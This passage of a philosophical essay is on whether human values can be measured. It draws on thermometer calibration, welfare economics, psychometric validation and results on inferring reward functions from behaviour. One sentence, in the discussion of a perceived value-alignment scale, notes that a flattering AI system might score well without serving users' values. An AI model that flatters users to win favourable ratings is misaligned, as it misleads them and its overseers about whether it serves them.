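| Hours | 10 | 2 | Feed |
| Rating | 3 | 9 | Friends |
| Hours × rating | 30 | 18 | Feed |
| Hours × (rating − 5) | −20 | 8 | Friends |

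Multiplying hours by ratings treats every hour rated above zero as a benefit, so enough dull hours will outweigh a good evening. If she uses 5 to mean neither good nor bad, an hour on the feed leaves her worse off, and the last rule is more sensible. The investigator could ask her what she means by a 5, but would then have to decide whether to trust the answer. A company that sells advertising on the feed has a reason to prefer counting hours.

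### The problem of the criterion

Step 2 is a version of an ancient puzzle that the sceptic Sextus Empiricus set out and Chisholm (1982) revived for modern philosophers in *The Problem of the Criterion*. To know whether things are as they seem, we need a procedure for telling true appearances from false ones. But to check whether the procedure works, we must already know which appearances are true.

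Chisholm contrasts sorting beliefs with sorting apples. We can separate good apples from bad because we already know how each kind looks, feels and tastes. With beliefs, we would first need a method for recognising good ones, and then a way to tell good methods from bad. He reduces the puzzle to two questions, "What do we know?" and "How are we to decide whether we know?" The sceptic says we can't answer either until we have answered the other. What Chisholm calls a "methodist" starts with a criterion and accepts whatever follows from it. A "particularist" starts with clear cases of knowledge, such as knowing that this is a hand, and works out criteria from them.

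Chisholm sides with the particularists. He calls the methodist's starting point "completely arbitrary" and complains that Hume, by accepting only what could be traced to sensation, became unable to say that there were trees or houses.

The same division exists among people who measure preferences. An economist who begins with the rule that preferences are patterns in choice, and accepts whatever it implies, is a methodist. Hausman argues like a particularist when he uses Romeo against that rule. We know that Romeo didn't prefer death to a life with Juliet, so a rule that implies he did must be wrong. This argument is persuasive because the case is so clear, and it would be much less persuasive if it relied on our simply knowing how much the woman values her feed.

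Particularism isn't a proof either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* explains that each of the three responses rests on an assumption that the other two reject, and that Chisholm thought the problem had no solution. It also describes reflective equilibrium, a method in which both the cases and the criteria can be revised. A person changes whichever fits worst with everything else she believes, until all of it is coherent.

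In *The Problem of the Criterion*, a forum post with the same title as Chisholm's lecture, Worley (2021) extends the puzzle to rulers. If you measure something as three inches tall, how do you know that the ruler is accurate, or that you read it correctly? Worley concludes that we have to assume something, and that our purposes determine what we assume. He adds that this is "not a license to believe whatever we want", since for most people the purpose should usually be to predict what they observe. He has also applied the puzzle to AI alignment. A program that infers what people want from their behaviour has to start with assumptions about how people make decisions, and the engineers who supply these assumptions draw on what they know and care about.

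If Worley is right about rulers, however, the puzzle doesn't show that values are more subjective than lengths. The AI researcher Abram Demski replied that the post conflates several problems. One is whether we can know anything for certain, which someone content with probable beliefs can ignore. So an investigator may have good evidence for a rule even if she can't prove it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, many contemporary accounts of knowledge also allow that we can learn from a source before we know it is reliable, much as children learn from their eyes before anyone has tested their sight.

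The same article notes a worry that this makes knowledge too easy. A platform could use hours to identify what its users value most, then "confirm" that hours measure value by observing that users spend the most hours on it. To avoid this circularity, an investigator needs a test that the rule could fail.

### Three meanings of "subjective"

A headache is subjective in the sense that it is a state of the person who has it. If values are states of mind, Maria's attachment to her life is subjective in the same sense. But a nurse can be right or wrong about whether a patient has a headache, so claims about subjective states can still be objective.

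A measurement may also be subjective because it *depends on an investigator's choice*, as a person's height depends on whether hair counts. Or it may be subjective because it is *arbitrary*, meaning there is no good reason to choose one rule over another. For a country with no cars yet, the choice between driving on the left and on the right might be arbitrary.

The drink-driving limit of 0.08 per cent blood alcohol depends on a choice but isn't arbitrary. In *The Limits of Data* (2024), an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen points out that some people are too impaired to drive below that level, and others can drive above it. Legislators use the figure because anyone with a breathalyser can apply it and get about the same result. Nguyen calls this *mechanical objectivity* and warns that people mistake it for accuracy. Still, lawmakers can defend 0.08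 per cent far better than 0.8 per cent, which would catch almost nobody because that much alcohol is usually fatal.

The argument about criteria shows at most that measurements of value depend on an investigator's choice. To show that they are arbitrary, it would also need the premise that no rule is better supported than any other, and step 4 gives no reason to believe this. Someone who chooses a rule to suit an interest has a reason, and other people can judge whether it is a good one. The company has a good reason to count hours if it wants to forecast advertising revenue, but a poor one if it wants to find out what its users care about.

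Step 5 also needs qualifying. As with height, once the investigator has chosen to measure hours, a rival using the same measure would also get ten and two. The investigator's choice matters only when she goes on to say that the woman *values* the feed more.

### How physicists tested the thermometer

Physicists once faced the same difficulty with temperature. Chang (2004), in *Inventing Temperature*, a history of how they overcame it, calls it the problem of nomic measurement. A physicist who wants to read temperature T from the height h of a column of liquid needs to know the law that connects them,

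T = f(h).

To discover f by experiment, she would have to record T and h together, but she can't record T until she knows f. These are steps 1 and 2 of the argument about values.

The early instruments were a mess. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, quotes Edmond Halley's complaint in 1693 that each workman marked his thermometers by a standard of his own. Fixed points, such as the freezing and boiling of water, gave makers two marks in common, though they had to make sure that water really did boil at the same temperature each time. Between the two marks the liquids still disagreed, as these figures from the NYU notes show:

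| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

When thermometers filled with different liquids give different readings, a physicist could say that each liquid defines its own temperature, so the readings don't conflict. She could also choose one liquid by convention, perhaps the one that makes the laws of heat simplest. Or, if she thought temperature was a real property with a single value, she could say that at most one reading was correct. Similarly, some people treat hours and ratings as measures of two different things, while others treat them as competing measures of the same thing.

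In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without knowing the true temperature. If a type of thermometer is accurate, any two of that type must agree when they are in the same place. According to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable*, mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass differed by more than 5°C at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3°C of each other.

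Regnault's test could rule out a type of instrument but couldn't prove one correct. Air thermometers might have agreed with each other and all been wrong, like the people who overstate their height on dating websites. According to the NYU notes, Regnault never showed that air expands evenly as it warms, and he compared thermometers only up to about 340°C.

Agreement between different methods can be informative even when each is weak. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of his kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank in them, and his conversion to degrees Fahrenheit gave figures that were much too high. Wedgwood's critics used other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool. Chang observes that none of these was better established than Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was that they agreed with one another.

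Physicists also used each imperfect standard to build a better one. They trusted early instruments partly because the readings rose when things felt hotter, and later trusted the instruments over the feeling. Chang calls this process of repeated correction *epistemic iteration*. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, eventually used the theory of heat to define temperature without relying on any particular substance. *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer* reports that Thomson and James Joule found that Regnault's air thermometers agreed with this scale for practical purposes.

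So step 3 doesn't follow from step 2. Regnault couldn't compare his thermometers with the true temperature, but he could find out that some were worse than others. Investigators can test measures of value in the same way. They can ask the woman to rate the same evening twice, and discard the rating scale if her two answers differ widely. They can also use clear cases as fixed points. For example, a measure that implies most parents don't care about their children must be wrong.

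### Where values differ from temperature

When thermometers gave different readings, physicists could treat the difference as an error because they expected one temperature in one place. When hours and ratings conflict, it isn't clear that either is wrong, because the woman may not spend the most time on what she enjoys most. Psychology also has no theory like Kelvin's to show how the two should be related. An investigator who wants a single number has to decide how to combine them.

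The decision may involve a kind of value judgement that physicists don't have to make. In *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?* (2018), the philosopher of science Anna Alexandrova uses the term *mixed claim* for an empirical hypothesis about causes or statistics in which at least one term presupposes a judgement about what is good or right. "Long commutes reduce well-being" is an example. Suppose a man hates the train but loves the job it takes him to. From the same data, a researcher who thinks that well-being consists of pleasant feelings may conclude that his commute harms him, while one who thinks it consists of achieving one's goals may conclude the opposite.

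This view often doesn't apply to measuring what people value, as opposed to how well their lives go. Someone can report that Maria values staying alive without thinking she is right to. But an investigator who wants to separate a person's values from her compulsions has to decide which of her impulses count. If he sets aside the hours she spends scrolling after midnight, he is treating her calmer judgement as a better guide to what she cares about. That decision is reasonable, but he can't justify it from her behaviour alone.

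Alexandrova wants scientists to keep making mixed claims, since a science of well-being that avoided them would no longer be about well-being. But she warns that researchers may impose their own values on the people they study, or may not notice that they have made a value judgement. To keep the research objective, she proposes that they make these judgements explicit, check whether people would dispute them, and settle the disputed ones with the people the research affects. Her proposal can't guarantee a correct answer, because a whole community may be wrong about what makes a life go well, and somebody must still decide whom to consult. But it does address the most troubling possibility in step 4, that one person's interests might decide the matter without anyone else knowing.

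Nguyen's essay raises a different difficulty, that institutions can't record everything that matters. He gives each of his students' papers a letter grade and several paragraphs of comments. In the comments, he can discuss originality with a student who tried to be original, or prose style with one who hopes to be a journalist. A dean can average thousands of grades but not thousands of comments. Strangers can use each other's data because the data leave out what only people who know the situation would understand. In older systems of land measurement, a "hide" was enough land to support a family, so an assessor had to know about the soil, the fish and the deer. Central governments preferred acres, which a stranger can measure.

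The categories also reflect somebody's interests (step 4). Nguyen takes an example from Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star's study of the International Classification of Diseases, which officials use to record causes of death. The classification has separate codes for falls from a chair, a bed, a wheelchair, a commode and playground equipment. For falls in the natural world, it has one code for cliffs and puts everything else, including trees and haystacks, under "other". This makes it more useful for studying accidents in cities than on farms.

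This supports the objection only in part. A coder who records a fall from a chair records something true, and a farmer's complaint would be about what the classification omits. Statisticians could add a code for haystacks, although Nguyen explains that this is hard because hundreds of national offices would have to change their forms. He also thinks some omissions are unavoidable in any data that many people must collect in the same way. He once asked machine learning researchers how they had defined "good art" for a system meant to produce it, and they said they had used the hours people spent watching Netflix. When he objected, they offered to use a better large dataset if he could show them one. He doubts one will ever exist. His argument concerns large institutions, however. An interviewer who spends a week with one person can ask about whatever matters to that person, though the results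 will be hard to compare with anyone else's.

Measuring people can also change what they value. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes a couple with fitness trackers who, on a European holiday, refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily target. Nguyen calls it *value capture* when people adopt a ready-made value, typically a simplified one such as a score, without adapting it to their own lives. He doesn't object to someone who counts steps for a few months, asks whether she feels any better, and drops the tracker if she doesn't.

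Value capture makes it harder to test a measure of value by checking whether it agrees with other measures. Suppose a researcher finds that people with high step counts are also the most satisfied with their fitness. This could mean that step counts measure what these people care about, or that using a tracker has led them to judge their fitness by their steps. Regnault didn't have this problem, because reading a thermometer doesn't change how air expands. Questionnaires may also miss the change in how people judge themselves. Nguyen describes academics who still say they value truth and understanding but judge their success by how often others cite them.

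### Welfare from choices alone

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), the economists B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel try to keep such judgements to a minimum. They accept that people choose inconsistently, and try to assess welfare from people's choices without assuming hidden preferences behind them.

They describe each choice by the set of available options, X, and an *ancillary condition*, d, which is a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but shouldn't matter to someone evaluating the outcome. The order of dishes on a menu is an example. An option x is then unambiguously better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the ancillary condition:

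x P* y if y ∉ C(X, d) for every observed (X, d) in which X contains both x and y,

where C(X, d) is the set of options the person is willing to choose.

This relation can't be circular if the data include choices from every set of options. If x were better than y, y better than z, and z better than x, a person offered all three could not choose any of them, because a better option would always be available. But she must choose something, so such a circle is impossible.

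Because the relation is this cautious, it often cannot rank two options. Suppose an employee joins a pension scheme when the form enrols her by default, but stays out when she has to tick a box to join. She has chosen each option over the other, so neither is unambiguously better. More data can make this worse, because observing a different choice in a new situation may remove a ranking and can never restore one.

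To get more answers, Bernheim and Rangel allow an economist to exclude choices that people made when they misunderstood their options. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road and are hit by a car from the right. Nobody concludes that these visitors wanted to be hit. If the employee didn't realise that the form required a tick, an economist can exclude the choice she made on it and conclude that she is better off in the scheme. Whether she understood the form is a question of fact, but excluding her choice because she misunderstood it is a judgement, though very few people would dispute it.

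Other exclusions are more controversial. At noon, the woman with the feed would choose to stop scrolling at eleven that night, but at eleven she chooses to continue. She knows the same facts both times. An economist who excludes her late choices because she is tired, or her early ones because she isn't yet tempted, is judging which choices should count. He also makes a judgement when he treats the time of day as an ancillary condition, since scrolling at eleven might be a different option from planning to scroll at eleven. Bernheim and Rangel have reduced the number of such judgements and made them easy to see, but their approach still requires some.

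### Validation in practice

Psychologists rarely have a true value to compare questionnaire scores with, so they test their questionnaires much as Regnault tested his thermometers. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed that researchers state how the thing they want to measure should relate to other things, then check whether the scores fit those predictions. If they don't, either the questionnaire or the theory is wrong.

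Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026) followed this approach in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* to measure how much people feel an AI system shares their values. They collected 1,429 statements from existing questionnaires and cut them to 274. Seven experts rated the relevance of each, which reduced the list to 106. About 600 people then each saw one of six scenarios, such as a household robot at work, and said how much they agreed with each statement.

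The researchers next used factor analysis, which looks for groups of statements that people answer in similar ways, to find how many attitudes lay behind the answers. One standard rule gave eight and another gave six. Hegemann and colleagues kept two, because a graph of how much each further factor explained levelled off after the second. They named these factors value understanding (roughly, whether the system seems to understand what matters to the user) and value manifestation (roughly, whether its actions reflect what matters to the user). They recognised that the two might be correlated, but used a technique that treats them as uncorrelated because it divided the statements more evenly between them.

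They then tested the scale on new participants and removed two more statements. The remaining 13 fitted the two factors well. As predicted, people who gave a system higher scores also trusted it more (correlations of 0.64 and 0.60 for the two factors) and found it less creepy (−0.54 and −0.45). A general liking for technology made little difference. On value manifestation, a self-driving car that waited for oncoming traffic to stop before turning scored well above one that made a risky turn.

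The results could have contradicted the researchers' expectations, and in places they did. One statement they dropped, about being able to influence the system's decisions, barely fitted the factor they had assigned it to. But the two factors may partly reflect how the statements are worded. All eight statements about understanding are favourable to the system, such as "can put itself in my shoes", and all five about manifestation are unfavourable, such as "led me away from what I wanted". Someone who tends to agree with any statement would agree with both groups, and so give the system a high score for understanding and a low one for manifestation. Researchers could test this by reversing some of the statements. The scale also measures only *perceived* alignment, so a system that flatters its users might score well without serving their values.

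Tests of AI models involve further choices about what to measure. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values as possible targets for an AI system. If a smoker who wants to quit asks an assistant to order cigarettes, her instructions conflict with her interests. A benchmark that gives the assistant a mark for ordering them gives her instructions priority over her interests.

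Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, examine tests of whether language models reflect disagreement between people. They separate what a model should do from whose opinions it should reflect. Asked whether a city should have more car-free streets, a model might cover the range of people's views, argue faithfully from one specified view, or give each answer as often as the public does. A model can succeed at one of these and fail at another. Of the 70 works Wu and Bodhwani gathered on this and related topics, 29 specified both one of these aims and a definite group of real people to compare the model with.

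The choice of group can completely change the result. In their example, two equally large groups answer a question with two options, A and B. In one group 80 per cent choose A, and in the other 20 per cent do. A model reverses the groups, predicting 20 per cent for the first and 80 per cent for the second. Over the whole population, people choose A half the time and so does the model, so its error is zero. Within each group, its error is

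|0.8 − 0.2| = 0.6,

on a scale where 1 is the worst possible. Surveying more people would not reveal the problem if the developer only compared totals. A developer who publishes the overall score alone has decided, perhaps without noticing, that it doesn't matter which group holds which opinion.

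## Whether behaviour can single out one set of values

An investigator who measures values by behaviour has to infer what people want from what they do. In Davidson's account, an observer faces this problem because people act on their beliefs, which may be false. A woman who picks an apple may have mistaken it for a pear. People also forget things, plan badly and give in to impulses. To infer the woman's values from her behaviour, an observer has to know how far she falls short of her own goals, which he can't know without already knowing those goals.

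In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that behaviour alone cannot rule out any set of values, and argued that a preference for simple explanations doesn't help.

### Planners and reward functions

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person's behaviour by a *policy*, π, which specifies what she would do in every possible situation. Her reward function R assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation. Her *planner* p is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour, including her skills, habits and errors. A planner and a reward function together fit the policy if

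p(R) = π.

Such a pair is a *decomposition* of the policy. Suppose Maria plays chess badly. In one decomposition, she is trying to win but overlooks threats, while in another she is trying to lose and does so skilfully.

To isolate the problem, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows Maria's whole policy. He can predict what she would do in any situation, so he would learn nothing by watching her for longer. They then prove that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. One such planner produces π whatever reward function it receives. A reward function on which Maria cares only about collecting bottle tops therefore fits everything she will ever do, if her planner is bad enough at collecting them.

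Three decompositions are especially easy to construct, and Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate:

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about Maria |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows π whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She never makes a mistake |
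| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always does what she wants least |

The greedy decomposition resembles the strictest form of revealed preference, which holds that Maria must have preferred whatever she chose. This decomposition fits her behaviour perfectly, but so do the other two.

The ambiguity matters for an AI system that has to act on Maria's behalf. The system's *regret* is how much worse it does, by her true reward function, than it could have done. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues which implies that, whatever the system does, its regret is at least half the greatest possible regret under some reward function.

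Under the reward function R that allows the greatest regret, the best policy has value V_max and the worst has value V_min. If the system's policy has value V under R, its regret is V_max − V under R and V − V_min under the reversed function −R. The two add up to V_max − V_min, the greatest possible regret, so at least one of them must be half of that or more. If the system must serve Maria either cake or salad and can't rule out any reward function, the best way to limit its worst case is to toss a coin. But this bound includes reward functions that nobody has ever had, so it doesn't show how badly a system would probably do with a real person.

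### Why simpler explanations don't help

Scientists often have several theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a decomposition by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. They argue as follows:

1. A program that outputs a planner and a reward function needs only a short addition to output Maria's policy, because it can apply one to the other. So no decomposition is much simpler than the policy.
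2. A program that outputs the policy needs only a short addition to output a degenerate decomposition, such as "give everything a reward of zero and follow this policy anyway".
3. So no decomposition is much simpler than the degenerate ones.

For any planner p, let −p be the planner that reverses the reward function it receives and then does what p would do. If p and the reward function R fit Maria's policy, so do −p and −R, because the two reversals cancel. The program for the reversed pair is hardly longer, so simplicity barely distinguishes Maria's values from their exact opposites.

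Armstrong and Mindermann also think that a sensible decomposition, one that matches our judgements about which of Maria's actions are mistakes, is more complex than the degenerate ones, which treat all of her behaviour alike. A sensible decomposition has to describe her biases in detail, including how much each one distorts each choice. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

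These results are only semi-formal. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible decomposition is the single character "0". Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, one where the short additions really are short, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable".

Their claim that sensible decompositions are more complex is a conjecture and may be false. If Maria's brain produces her behaviour by applying something like a planner to something like a reward function, the shortest program for her policy might do the same. The sensible decomposition would then be about as simple as the degenerate ones, but simplicity would still give an observer little reason to choose it.

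Other measures of simplicity don't seem to work better. Penalising slow programs doesn't rule out the indifferent planner, since it runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes the three degenerate pairs, but probably not mixtures of them, such as a planner that is indifferent on weekdays and greedy at weekends.

### Cake or salad

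Suppose that Maria takes cake in the canteen 73 per cent of the time and salad the rest. Many methods in inverse reinforcement learning assume that people usually, but not always, choose what they value more. The most common version, *Boltzmann rationality*, gives the odds of her taking cake as

odds = exp(β × (R_cake − R_salad)),

where β is how reliably her choices follow her rewards, like γ in the simulations by Choi and colleagues. Odds of 73 to 27 are about 2.7, or e, so β times the difference in reward must equal 1. Several pairs of numbers satisfy this:

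| Reading | β | Reward for cake minus reward for salad |
|---|---|---|
| She likes cake much more and chooses carelessly | 1 | 1 |
| She likes cake a little more and chooses carefully | 2 | 0.5 |
| She likes salad more and tends to choose what she likes less | −1 | −1 |

Watching her choose among other dishes wouldn't help, because only the product of β and the difference in reward affects her choices. For most purposes, it doesn't matter whether she likes cake much more or only a little more. Halving all her rewards doesn't change how she ranks any options, even risky ones, so an assistant should bring her cake either way. The size of her preference would matter only if the assistant had to compare her with someone else, for instance to decide whether she or a colleague wanted the last slice more. But if β is negative, the assistant should bring her salad.

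Few people would believe that Maria systematically picks what she likes less. But a much more ordinary story also implies that she is better off with salad. Suppose she values her health and so prefers salad by 1, but the sight of the cake adds a temptation of 2 when she chooses:

odds = exp(β × (R_cake − R_salad + 2)).

With β = 1 and a difference of −1, the odds are again e, and she takes cake 73 per cent of the time.

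An observer can test this story against the simplest version of the view that Maria likes cake by having her order a day ahead, when no cake is in sight. If she merely gives in to temptation, she should order cake only 27 per cent of the time, but if she likes cake, she should still order it 73 per cent of the time. Even if she orders less cake in advance, the observer can't rule out that she prefers cake at noon and salad the day before. A reward function may give different numbers in different situations, and the theorem guarantees that some function of this kind will always fit.

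### What remains unknown when the planner is known

There is less ambiguity when the observer knows the planner and has to find only the reward function. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what ambiguity about the reward function remains even with unlimited data of various kinds. For a Boltzmann-rational person with a known β, two kinds of change to the reward function have no effect on behaviour.

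One is *potential shaping*. Let s be the situation before an action a and s′ the situation after it, and let γ be a number between 0 and 1 that says how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. The new reward function is

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ can assign any number to each situation. It is as if Maria received a deposit whenever she arrived somewhere and paid it back when she left. Over a long sequence of steps the deposits and repayments cancel, apart from the repayment for the place where she began. Since she can't change where she began, the extra rewards give her no reason to act differently.

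The other change moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. Suppose Maria cycles to work instead of taking a bus worth 4 to her, and that it rains on half of all days. She has to decide before she knows the weather. These reward functions all give cycling an average value of 5, so they all predict that she will usually cycle:

| Reward for cycling | On a dry day | On a wet day | Average if it rains half the time | Average if it rains 90% of the time |
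|---|---|---|---|---|
| She hates rain | 10 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| She doesn't mind rain | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| She loves rain | 0 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Skalse and colleagues regard ambiguity as a problem only if it affects what someone wants to use the reward function for. An assistant that plans Maria's journeys in her home town doesn't need to know which row is right, but it does if she moves to a town where it rains 90 per cent of the time, because the bus is better for her there if she hates rain. Skalse and colleagues prove the much stronger result that wherever the probabilities in the new environment differ from those in the old one, a reward function that fits the old behaviour may assign any average value to an action.

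The remedy is to watch Maria in both towns. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved that this can work for a planner similar to the Boltzmann one. An observer who sees behaviour in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount rates, can recover the reward function except for a constant added to every reward. This doesn't get around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because an unknown planner can produce any behaviour in the second town too.

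Mistakes can even help an observer who knows how people make them. Suppose someone repeatedly compares two pieces of text, as raters do in reinforcement learning from human feedback. If she always picks the one she values more, the observer learns only which one that is. If she picks it 73 per cent of the time and he knows that β is 1, he can also calculate that she values it 1 unit more than the other. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited comparisons like these, covering sequences of every length, would determine the reward for everything that can happen. But they warn that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the errors, which nobody knows for real raters.

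### When the assumed planner is wrong

In practice an observer works with a planner that is at least slightly wrong. Suppose that Maria's true planner is g and her true reward function is R*, but the observer assumes the planner f. He sees the behaviour g(R*) and looks for a reward function R_h such that

f(R_h) = g(R*).

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows when this error is harmless. Skalse and Abate proved that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order only if one can be turned into the other by the two changes above and multiplication by a positive number. Halving Maria's rewards therefore keeps the order, but reversing them does not, because that multiplies them by −1. A wrong planner is harmless if it has the same effect as one of these changes. If Maria's β is 2 and the observer assumes it is 1, he only doubles her rewards.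 But if he ignores temptation, he may conclude that she likes cake when she would rather have salad.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that a very mild error in the planner can lead to a very large error in the inferred rewards. They measure the error in the rewards by a distance between 0 and 1 that ignores the rewards' overall size, so a reward function and its reverse are always 1 apart, however weak the preferences are. Suppose Maria prefers salad to cake by only 0.1, but the temptation of cake is 0.2. She takes cake about 52 per cent of the time, and an observer who ignores the temptation infers that she prefers cake by 0.1. His error is as large as the measure allows, but it will do her very little harm. The result is therefore a good reason to distrust inferred rewards, though the harm may be smaller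 than "very large errors" suggests.

Researchers have tried to build better planners. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe models that include people's attitudes to risk, or their tendency to give much more weight to rewards that are close at hand. They report that Chan and colleagues tested many biases from psychology and found that wrong planners can lead to large errors, but that more accurate planners reduced them. A better account of human reasoning can therefore improve estimates even if it is incomplete. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data and ran into serious practical difficulties. Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone will ever have a completely accurate planner, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

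In the standard models, people discount the future at a constant rate, so Maria would never be tempted to switch from salad to cake just because lunch was getting closer. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) extends the study of ambiguity to agents who don't discount at a constant rate.

### What language models infer from choices

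A record of choices may fit both a value and some superficial feature of the options. Suppose a patient always picks doctors who take time to explain the treatment, and all of them happen to practise family medicine. An AI assistant could conclude that she wants clear explanations or that she wants family doctors. If she later needs a specialist, the two conclusions lead to different recommendations.

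Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Deep Value Benchmark*, where they tested whether language models attribute a user's choices to values or to superficial features. They showed each model 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user between two AI tools. The chosen tool always combined the same value with the same superficial feature, such as avoiding harm and using formal language. The rejected tool might combine justice with informal language. They then swapped the features and asked which tool the user would choose next, one that avoided harm in informal language or one that promoted justice in formal language.

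Nine models from Google, OpenAI and Meta followed the deeper value in only 30 per cent of about 105,000 answers. Every model scored below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. Showing the models 40 choices instead of 5 made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones. In a further experiment, asking the models to reason step by step reduced the figure to 25 per cent, apparently because their reasoning often mentioned the superficial features. Instructing them to follow the deeper value raised it only to 33 per cent. The companies have since replaced all nine models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

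The examples fit both conclusions equally well, so a model that followed the formal language did not misread them. The 30 per cent is better understood as a measure of what the models assume when the data are ambiguous. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that predicting from the value isn't always reasonable, and that they tested an extreme case in which the value and the feature always occur together.

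The researchers also asked people to check the materials. When told which value the user held, participants predicted the matching choice in 91 per cent of trials. The models also did well when told which values the options represented, so their difficulty seems to lie in working out the value from the choices. But these checks don't show what people would conclude from the choices alone. If most people would follow the value, people share an assumption that the models lack. If most wouldn't, a score of 30 per cent would be less worrying.

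### Evidence besides behaviour

People usually use more than behaviour to work out what their friends want. They listen to what their friends say, know something about how humans evolved, and could in principle look at their friends' brains. It isn't obvious that the theorem still applies given this extra evidence.

Speech is of limited help because it is part of behaviour. Maria's policy includes what she would answer if someone asked whether she wanted cake, and some planner would make her say "yes" even if she hated it. The observer has to assume that she means what she says, as any interpreter does on Davidson's account, but he can't derive that assumption from her policy.

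Evolution makes it far more likely that Maria wants food and safety than that she wants only bottle tops. But the observer needs to explain how a creature's wants relate to what natural selection favoured. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss the idea that many apparent biases were efficient ways to pursue goals in our ancestors' environment. They object that this wrongly assumes human goals are roughly the same as what selection favoured. For example, people use contraception even though selection favours having children.

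Brains are the most promising source of further evidence, because two people with the same policy may differ in what happens inside their brains. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice holds strong cards in a poker game against Bob and matches his bet rather than folding. She may want the money and think her cards will win, or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and think from his confident manner that he has the better hand.

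Suppose we can read the procedure in Alice's head. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and bets when the chance is above one half, she seems to want the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's manner and bets when the chance is *below* one half, she seems to want him to win. To tell these apart, we need to know which part of the procedure represents the cards and which represents Bob's manner. The parts of a brain aren't labelled, but finding out what they represent looks like an ordinary scientific problem. Experimenters can change one thing at a time and see which cells respond.

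If planners and reward functions describe real parts of a person, evidence about the brain can count against some decompositions that fit the behaviour perfectly. The indifferent planner, for example, implies that no representation of rewards in Maria's brain affects what she does. The experiments in which electric current changed monkeys' choices are evidence against a similar claim about monkeys.

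### Agreement about mistakes

People also judge each other's goals and mistakes, and they often agree. If a man puts salt in his coffee and makes a face, nearly everyone will say he wanted sugar. The theorem applies to human observers too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they haven't learned from observation, and call these *normative assumptions*.

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give some examples. One is that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Another is that moral values matter more than tastes. They express the need for such assumptions in terms of information. If H is the amount of uncertainty about something, then

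H(R, p) > H(π),

because a reward function and a planner together determine the policy, but many pairs lead to the same one. They conclude that an algorithm can't learn values from unlabelled behaviour, and that people have to label at least some of the data by supplying such assumptions.

The word "normative" covers two different kinds of claim here. The claim that a red-faced, shouting man is angry is factual, and someone could check it by measuring his pulse or asking him an hour later. The claim that moral values matter more than tastes is normative if it is meant as a rule for how an AI system should settle conflicts between them, but factual if it means only that Maria puts morality first.

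Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that to infer Maria's preferences, an observer needs an assumption that her behaviour can't supply. They treat this as an instance of the gap between "is" and "ought", but that seems hasty, because the claim that Maria would rather have salad is descriptive. Facts other than her behaviour might supply the assumption.

People also don't always agree about which choices are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Miller, in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite work by Slovic and Tversky on the Allais paradox, a pair of gambles in which many people's choices break a standard rule of rational choice. The participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. An observer who uses common sense to identify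 mistakes may therefore be relying on the assumptions of their own culture.

### The line between a bias and a preference

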